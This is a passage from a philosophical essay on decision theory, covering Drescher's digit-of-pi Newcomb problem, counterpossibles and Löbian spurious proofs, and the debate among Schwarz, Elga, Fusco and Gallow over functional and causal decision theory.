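If c is 50%, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000,500. Two-boxing is better whenever c is above about one-third, and a functional agent would choose it too. The lottery still draws composite numbers just as often, but the agent's strategy now determines whether it is in the game when one is drawn. Two-boxing therefore raises the agent's total chance of collecting the $2 million.

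This depends on the lottery paying nothing when there is no game. If it paid the agent on every composite number, even when there was no game, both strategies would collect the $2 million equally often. Two-boxing would then gain $1,000 when the number was composite and lose $1,000,000 when it was prime, so one-boxing would be better unless c was above 99.9%.

The same change would make it reasonable to two-box for the sake of a zero in Drescher's problem. Suppose the agent's $10 million ticket pays out only if the digit is zero and the large box is full. A one-boxer never collects, because its box is empty whenever the digit is zero, while a two-boxer collects one time in ten. Including the money in the boxes, one-boxing is worth $900,100 and two-boxing is worth $1,101,000. A functional agent would take both boxes, because its choice affects whether a zero digit pays out, though not the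 digit itself. Drescher's agent cares about the digit whether or not the box is full, so two-boxing gives it no such advantage.

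## What may be held fixed when the alternative is impossible

Suppose an agent looking at the million will take only the large box, and the digit of pi is 7. Both are mathematical facts. A program can return only one output on a given input, so "C returns two-box" is as impossible as "the digit is zero". To weigh its options, the agent must imagine returning "two-box", and every repair so far requires it to do so without imagining a different digit. Yudkowsky himself raised this objection when he told Drescher that D is as constant as E. Wei Dai's world program and the graphs of functional decision theory give good payoffs only because the people who draw them up let the forecast vary with C but hold the digit fixed.

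### Four reasons to vary the choice and not the digit

Functional decision theory lets D vary with C because they compute the same function. An agent that imagined C returning "two-box" while the simulation still one-boxed would be imagining a function with two values for one input. This is a good reason to change D but a weaker reason to hold E fixed, because mathematics also connects programs that compute different functions. If the digit is 7 and C returns "one-box", then "C returns two-box if and only if the digit is zero" is true, since both halves are false. An agent that kept this statement while imagining that C returns "two-box" would also have to imagine that the digit is zero. A defender can say that the agent should keep only the connections that follow from how the programs are written, without using what they return. That rule covers the match between C and D, but it has the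 same gap as Yudkowsky's causal boundary, since a proof about the two programs might one day connect C and E as well.

Another answer appeals to the agent's ignorance, which explains how it can consider an impossible output without contradiction, but not which other facts should change with that output. The agent can imagine returning "two-box" because it hasn't finished deliberating and doesn't know that this is impossible. But it doesn't know the digit either, so for the same reason it can imagine changing the digit too. An agent that has one-boxed in a thousand similar games may even be nearly certain of its choice while having no idea about the digit. If ignorance determined what could change, its choice would seem settled and the digit open, which is wrong because the agent can still ask what would happen if it two-boxed.

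The direction of explanation is a better guide to what to hold fixed. C returns "one-box" because of how the agent's program weighs money, predictors and boxes, and D is true for the same reason. The digit is 7 because of the ratio between a circle's circumference and its diameter, not because of the agent's reasoning. So when the agent imagines its reasoning ending differently, it should change D and hold E fixed. It should not hold fixed the statement that exactly one of them is true, because D and E explain that statement and it doesn't explain them. Most people would accept these verdicts, but nobody has a general account of when one mathematical fact explains another, which was also the problem with Yudkowsky's graph of mathematical facts.

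One can also justify a way of imagining alternatives by how useful it is in choosing. An agent that varies D and holds E fixed will one-box, while an agent that varies both will two-box and, as in Drescher's trials, earn far less on average. One can check this without imagining false arithmetic, because the trials compare different programs facing actual digits of pi. Varying the output is useful because the agent produces it by imagining alternatives and comparing them, while nothing the agent imagines affects how module E calculates pi.

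A causal decision theorist will object that this judges the agent by its policy. A belief can also be useful but false, as it would be if a predictor paid people for believing that 7 is even. Someone who wants to know what *would* have been in the box needs an account of what makes a claim about that true.

### Why all unchosen options would look the same

The usual account gives a discouraging answer. On the theories of Stalnaker and Lewis, every counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause) is true. Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends this view. One of his arguments runs as follows:

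1. For the purpose of evaluating counterfactuals, the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible worlds in which it is true.
2. "If A were so, B would be so" is about what would hold if A held. Its truth therefore depends only on which worlds make A true and which of those also make B true.
3. If A is impossible, both sets are empty, whatever B is. All counterpossibles must therefore have the same truth value.
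4. "If A were so, A would be so" is true for every A, including an impossible one.

Therefore all counterpossibles are true. Williamson also gives a shorter argument for this. If A could not be true without B, then B would be true if A were. An impossible A could not be true at all, so it could not be true without B, whatever B is.

For an agent that will one-box, this makes "If C returned two-box, the large box would be empty" true. It is also true that if C returned two-box, the large box would be full, the digit would be zero, and the digit would be 7. Every option the agent doesn't take would lead to every outcome, good and bad, so all those options are equally good.

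Ignorance of its own choice doesn't rescue the agent, as a short calculation shows. On the standard view, "If C returned A, O would follow" is true either if C does not return A, or if C returns A and O does follow. Its probability is therefore

P(C does not return A) + P(C returns A and O follows)

Suppose the agent considers its two options equally likely. The first term then gives each outcome a probability of 50%, whichever option the agent is considering. The weights add up to more than one, so the total is no longer a proper expected value. The options differ only in the second term, which depends on what is true in the cases where the agent really takes each one. This ranks the options by how good the news would be, as evidential decision theory does, and the agent takes both boxes to get a zero.

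### If Hobbes had squared the circle

Many counterpossibles seem false, and some philosophers take this as evidence against the standard view. Williamson discusses an example from Daniel Nolan. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought he had squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible. The example is the claim that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would have cared. This sounds false, because the children would have known nothing about it and had more urgent worries. On the standard view, both this claim and the claim that they would not have cared are true.

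There are also theoretical reasons for wanting some counterpossibles to be false. Nominalists believe that numbers do not exist, but they want to use physics that refers to numbers. Some propose treating mathematics as a useful fiction and asking what the physical world would be like if numbers existed and everything physical were just as it is. If numbers are impossible, as many nominalists think, the standard view makes every answer to this question correct, so they can't learn anything about the physical world this way.

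Williamson accepts that the urge to call such sentences false is strong, and he counts it as some evidence against his view. He thinks the urge comes from a rule of thumb for judging conditionals that is usually reliable but fails here. He also denies that his view makes counterpossibles useless. Someone who suspects that Plato and Socrates were the same man can learn something from a trustworthy person who says, "If Plato had been identical with Socrates, 2 + 2 would have been 5." Because 2 + 2 could not have been 5, the listener can infer that Plato and Socrates were different men.

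Deriving a contradiction from an assumption is useful in mathematical proof but does very little to guide choice. If an agent learns that returning "two-box" would make 2 + 2 equal 5, it knows that it won't return "two-box" but still doesn't know whether two-boxing is a good idea.

To avoid the standard view in the digit-of-pi problem, a decision theorist has to reject the principle that necessarily equivalent suppositions have the same consequences. No possible world contains a different output of C or a different digit, so the two suppositions correspond to the same empty set of worlds. Any theory that uses only possible worlds must therefore say that the same things would follow from each. The usual way to treat them differently is to add impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things could not have been. In some of these, C returns "two-box" and the digit is still 7, while in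 others C returns "two-box" and the digit is zero. Impossible worlds allow a distinction between D and E but don't explain it, because the agent still needs a reason to consult the first kind and not the second.

### Proofs that make themselves true

A program could try to avoid the question by searching for proofs. For each option A, it looks for a proof of "if I return A, the payout is u", using the ordinary "if" of elementary logic, and takes the option with the highest payout it has proved. It doesn't need to consider impossible worlds or know what it will return. This works well in the original Newcomb's problem with an exact simulation, where the program can prove from the world program's code that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000.

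It can break down in a much easier problem. An agent may take $5 or $10. Let S be the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." The agent first searches for a proof of S. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and if not, it takes the $10. One would expect it to take the $10, because S looks false. But the following argument shows otherwise:

1. Suppose S has a proof that the agent can find. The agent then takes the $5.
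2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true as well, because in elementary logic an "if" statement with a false first part is true.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's own logical system can prove this, since it can describe the agent's code.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, applies to any consistent system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic. If the system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S.

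So S has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5. Decision theorists call such a proof spurious, although it contains no error and S turns out to be true. The problem is in step 3, where "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true just because the agent doesn't take the $10. The ordinary "if" has the same defect as the standard view of counterpossibles.

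One remedy is to stop the agent from proving what it will do. The programmer adds a rule that if the agent ever proves that it won't take some option, it must take that option at once. A system that proves only truths then cannot prove that the agent will refuse the $10, because such a proof would cause the agent to take it. This also rules out S. The system can easily prove "if I take the $10, I get $10", and combining that with S would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. (An agent that can search only for short proofs has less protection, since it may find S before it finds the conclusion that triggers the rule.)

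The rule keeps the agent ignorant of its own choice, but it does not solve Drescher's problem. If the agent sees the million and adds "exactly one of D and E is true" to its premises, it can prove "if I return two-box, the digit is zero" in a few lines, without proving anything about what it will return. So the rule never applies, and an agent that wants a zero takes both boxes.

An agent that could also compute the digit would do even worse under this rule. Suppose the digit is 7. The agent sees the full box and proves from it that D is true and therefore that it will one-box, so the rule makes it two-box. If the digit is zero, the agent proves that it will two-box, so the rule makes it one-box. The simulation's result is always the opposite of what would fill the large box, so the agent always finds that box empty. An agent that used the digit to choose would find a million every time.

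### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he explains why he doubts that anyone can make the suppositions the theory requires.

He starts with proof by contradiction. Mathematicians who suppose that there is a largest prime accept that anything derivable from this supposition would then be true, including a contradiction. If functional agents reason the same way, everything follows from a false claim about their decision function, as it does on the standard view of counterpossibles.

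The agent's probabilities may also be inconsistent. While imagining a different output, the agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the output is not different. The agent is then certain of some premises but gives probability 0 to something they imply, which breaks the rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares said that a theorem by Joyce, which derives causal decision theory from assumptions about rational preference, could be adapted to their theory. Schwarz points out that the theorem requires probabilities that obey those rules.

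Schwarz also asks whether an agent that imagines its decision function giving a different output for one problem may hold fixed the function's outputs for all other problems. If it may not, the theory might recommend an act because of the benefits of doing something else in another situation. This matters little in the digit-of-pi problem, since one-boxing in front of a full box is better whatever the agent does on finding an empty one.

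He suggests a simpler supposition, in which an agent could ask what would happen if it were the kind of agent that two-boxes. Such agents are possible, so the question doesn't involve false mathematics. For the same reason, he rejects Yudkowsky's claim that causal theorists also have to imagine the impossible. When they imagine a person taking one box, they can imagine that the person has a decision function that returns "one-box". Which function a person has is contingent, even though each function's outputs are not.

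This proposal gives a clear answer about D and E. If the agent in front of the boxes had been a two-boxer, the predictor would have simulated a different program, so D could have been false. The digit would still have been 7, because it is 7 in every possible world. The agent can therefore let the forecast vary while holding the digit fixed, without using a graph of mathematical facts.

But timeless decision theory was meant to give distant copies a reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and this proposal, like surgery on an agent's circuitry, does not, because supposing that *this* player had a different program doesn't change the other player. An agent could suppose instead that all agents of its kind had a different program, but then it would need to know which agents those are. The proposal also requires letting the past vary with the agent's character, which Schwarz doesn't think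 is relevant to what the agent should do now.

Schwarz's Procreation case shows how odd the results can be when an agent supposes that functional decision theory gives different advice than it does. A man is deciding whether to have children and is sure that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory tells him to have children. Schwarz concludes that its followers lead much worse lives in this case than causal decision theorists do.

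One commenter replied that the example is incoherent if each generation is certain to choose as the last one did. Each man has children because his father would have chosen as he does, but the first ancestor had no such reason, so the line never begins. If each generation is only likely to choose as the last one did, the commenter argued, refusing to have children still makes it less likely that one exists, so the theory does better. Schwarz answered that his examples assume imperfect matches between generations, so nothing in them is impossible, and that he could see no statistical sense in which functional agents do better in Procreation. The commenter counts sons who were never born as losses, while Schwarz compares the lives of people who exist.

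Another reader argued that someone facing blackmail can't assume they are real, because they may be the hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast, and very probably are if they would refuse to pay. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

### Two bets on the laws of nature

Causal theorists can avoid imagining impossible mathematics, but they have a similar problem with physics. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and the past together determine what every agent will do. An agent that imagines acting differently must therefore imagine a different past or a violation of the laws, although it cannot causally influence either.

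The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into an argument against causal decision theory. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P that he has written on a slip of paper:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the past was such as to lead Suzie to take Bet 2. She wins $1 if she takes Bet 2, since P is then true, and loses $1 if she takes Bet 1, since P is then false. Because she has no causal influence on the past and Bet 1 pays more whether or not P is true, causal decision theory recommends Bet 1, which she is certain to lose.

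In *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021), Adam Elga builds on Ahmed's work to show that the problem affects a family of theories. Let L be the statement that a particular set of deterministic laws holds without exception. The agent's evidence makes L more than 50% likely. Let H be the statement that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with those laws, implies that the agent raises its hand now. The agent is certain that moving its hand has no causal influence on L or H.

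In the first problem, the agent cares only about endorsing the truth, and raising its hand endorses L:

| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | 1 | 0 |
| Keep hand down | 0 | 1 |

In the second, it gets a large prize M if H is true and a small prize T for keeping its hand down:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
| Keep hand down | M + T | T |

The second table has the same form as Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million in the large box. Elga considers three claims:

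1. In the first problem, the agent should raise its hand, because L is probably true.
2. In the second, it should keep its hand down, because this pays T more whether or not H is true.
3. Some theory gives both answers by valuing each option at its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it.

The third claim allows for a very wide range of theories, including the evidential one and the usual versions of the causal one. They differ only in how they work out probabilities on a supposition. Elga proves that the three claims cannot all be true. Two combinations are impossible. If L is true and the agent raises its hand, H must be true, and if L is true and the agent keeps its hand down, H must be false. The probabilities on each supposition are therefore:

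| | H and L | H, not L | L, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing it raises its hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing it keeps its hand down | 0 | d | e | g |

For the agent to raise its hand in the first problem, endorsing L must be worth more than denying it:

a > d + g

For it to keep its hand down in the second, M × (a + b) must be less than M × d + T. This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so

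a + b ≤ d

It follows that a is at most d − b but greater than d + g. That would make b + g less than zero, and probabilities cannot be negative.

Suppose the agent is 90% confident in L whichever option it imagines. Then H must be at least 90% likely when the agent imagines raising its hand, and at most 10% likely when it imagines keeping its hand down, so the agent cannot hold the laws fixed without letting the past vary. Elga proves more generally that if L is more than 50% likely, no way of supposing acts can leave the probabilities of both L and H unchanged.

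Elga describes several responses but doesn't choose between them. Some philosophers let the past vary with the act, which means giving up the causal answer in the second problem. Joyce doubts that cases like these are genuine Newcomb decisions, because if L is true, one of the agent's two apparent options is unavailable. Others use counterfactuals with impossible worlds, and Elga includes an earlier proposal by Schwarz in this group. Causal theorists who use such counterfactuals will need some of the tools that functional decision theory is criticized for needing.

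### Beliefs that change during deliberation

Melissa Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's algebra but questions what it shows. Elga's proof uses one set of probabilities for both problems. Fusco argues that an agent may start both problems with the same beliefs but hold different ones by the time it decides, because learning about the prizes changes what it expects to do.

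In one of Fusco's examples, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the agent to go there. The agent is initially 75% confident that it will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and leaving is worth $3.75. But if the agent sets off for Secaucus, it becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw this, and by the time it is nearly there, leaving looks better. Whichever town it chooses, it will believe that it did better than it would have in the other. Fusco calls such cases "nice".

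In Brian Skyrms's theory, an agent repeatedly adjusts its expectations toward whichever option currently looks better, and such an agent would stay in Hoboken. Fusco prefers a more permissive rule under which the agent may choose either town, since either choice looks best once the agent is sure of making it. In a Newcomb problem, by contrast, two-boxing looks $1,000 better whatever the agent expects to do. Fusco concludes that an agent can raise its hand in Elga's first problem and keep it down in his second, because its beliefs have developed differently by the time it acts.

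Elga might reply that the agent could face both problems at once. Fusco answers that adding the prizes together creates a new decision problem. If endorsing L correctly is worth $2,000 and keeping the hand down earns $1,000, neither option is better in every case, so the dominance argument no longer applies.

Fusco's reply deals with the proof that compares the two problems, but it is less clear that it deals with Elga's more general result, which needs only one problem and one set of probabilities. As long as an agent remains more than 50% confident in L, it cannot hold both L and H fixed while imagining each act, however its expectations about its act develop. Fusco says that her approach can give advice without settling whether the past or the laws would have been different. But to calculate that raising its hand is better in the first problem, the agent has to hold the laws fixed and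 let the past vary, and in the second it has to do the reverse. Elga had mentioned a theory in which the way of supposing changes from one problem to another, and said that it would need a rule for when to change.

### Different models for different questions

Dmitri Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, wants to keep both of the following statements in a deterministic world:

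- If you had chosen differently, there would have been no violation of the laws.
- If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.

On the usual theories of counterfactuals, it can't be true both that the laws would have been unviolated and that the initial conditions would have been unchanged if you had chosen differently. If two things would each have been true, then anything they jointly imply would also have been true, and these two jointly imply that you make the choice you actually made.

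If we give up either statement, causal decision theory recommends bad bets. Suppose you are certain that the laws are never violated. One bet pays $10 if there is no violation and nothing if there is. Another pays $1 if there is no violation and $11 if there is. You should obviously take the first. But if choosing differently would have required a violation, then someone who takes the first bet must think that the second would have paid $11, and someone who takes the second must think that the first would have paid nothing. Either way, the second bet looks better by $1, so causal decision theory recommends it. Gallow gives a matching pair of bets on the initial conditions, where the theory also recommends the wrong bet if we let those conditions vary.

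Gallow's solution is to evaluate counterfactuals in small causal models, much like Pearl's graphs. A counterfactual is true if it holds in a correct model, and a model can be correct only if its variables are distinct, which requires at least that every combination of their values be possible. One correct model may contain your choice and whether the laws are violated, and another may contain your choice and the initial conditions. Your choice influences neither the laws nor the initial conditions, so it's true that the laws would still have held if you had chosen differently, and also true that the initial conditions would have been the same. But no correct model contains all three variables, because you can't choose differently while the laws and initial conditions both stay the same. Gallow's theory therefore doesn't settle whether *both* would have stayed the same.

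Causal decision theory can now recommend the sensible bet on the laws and the sensible bet on the initial conditions, but Gallow is unsure what a person should do when offered a bet on both together. He denies that if two facts are each outside someone's control, their combination must be too. Suppose you leave a coin untossed. You can't control whether it would land heads or whether it would land tails, but you can control whether "it doesn't land heads and it doesn't land tails" is true by deciding whether to toss it.

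### From laws of nature to digits of pi

The conflict has the same structure in Drescher's problem. Consider an agent that sees the million and one-boxes, so its digit is not zero. Three claims about what would have happened if it had two-boxed are each attractive:

- The large box would still have been full.
- The simulator would still have been right.
- The digit would still not have been zero.

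If the agent two-boxes, a correct forecast and a nonzero digit leave the box empty. A full box, an accurate simulator and a nonzero digit therefore cannot all be held fixed, though any two of them can. Drescher gives up the full box, and a causal theorist gives up the simulator's accuracy. Under timeless decision theory, with its original definition of dependence, the digit is not held fixed.

Elga's general result applies almost word for word, with the full box in place of L and a nonzero digit in place of H. If the simulator is never wrong, one-boxing in front of a full box implies a nonzero digit, and two-boxing implies a zero. The agent can see the million, so it is far more than 50% confident that the box is full. It therefore can't hold both the box and the digit fixed while imagining each choice. The proof requires the agent's probabilities to be consistent with one another, but it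 doesn't require a different digit to be possible in any deeper sense. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that some problems people blame on causal decision theory are problems for theories of subjunctive supposition, the kind of supposing expressed by "if it were". Drescher had made a similar diagnosis of timeless decision theory.

Fusco's idea of a nice case, in which each choice looks best to an agent that is sure of making it, also applies here. It describes the weakness in Yudkowsky's repair, which lets an agent's expectations about its own choice affect which option looks better. An agent certain that it will one-box values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at only $1,000. An agent certain that it will two-box values two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at nothing. Fusco's permissive rule would allow either choice, while under Skyrms's theory the agent would move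 toward whichever choice its initial expectations favored. Neither would guarantee the one-boxing that Drescher wants.

The comparison breaks down because there are presumably possible worlds with different laws of nature, in which a bet on the laws can be evaluated, but none with a different digit. This makes it easier to defend holding the digit fixed than holding the laws fixed. If the agent imagines a different physical act, as a causal theorist does, or a different program in its head, as Schwarz suggests, the digit stays the same under the ordinary theory of counterfactuals. The difficulty returns only if the agent imagines its own program giving a different output, which is impossible in the same way as a different digit.

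Gallow's models can't represent that kind of supposition. He requires every combination of the variables' values to be possible, so a model can't include more than one value for the digit or for the output of C. It can include more than one value for the agent's physical act and for the contents of the box. Since the act doesn't influence the contents, the model implies that the box would still have been full if the agent had taken both boxes. An agent that follows causal decision theory with this model holds the digit of pi fixed and takes the extra $1,000.
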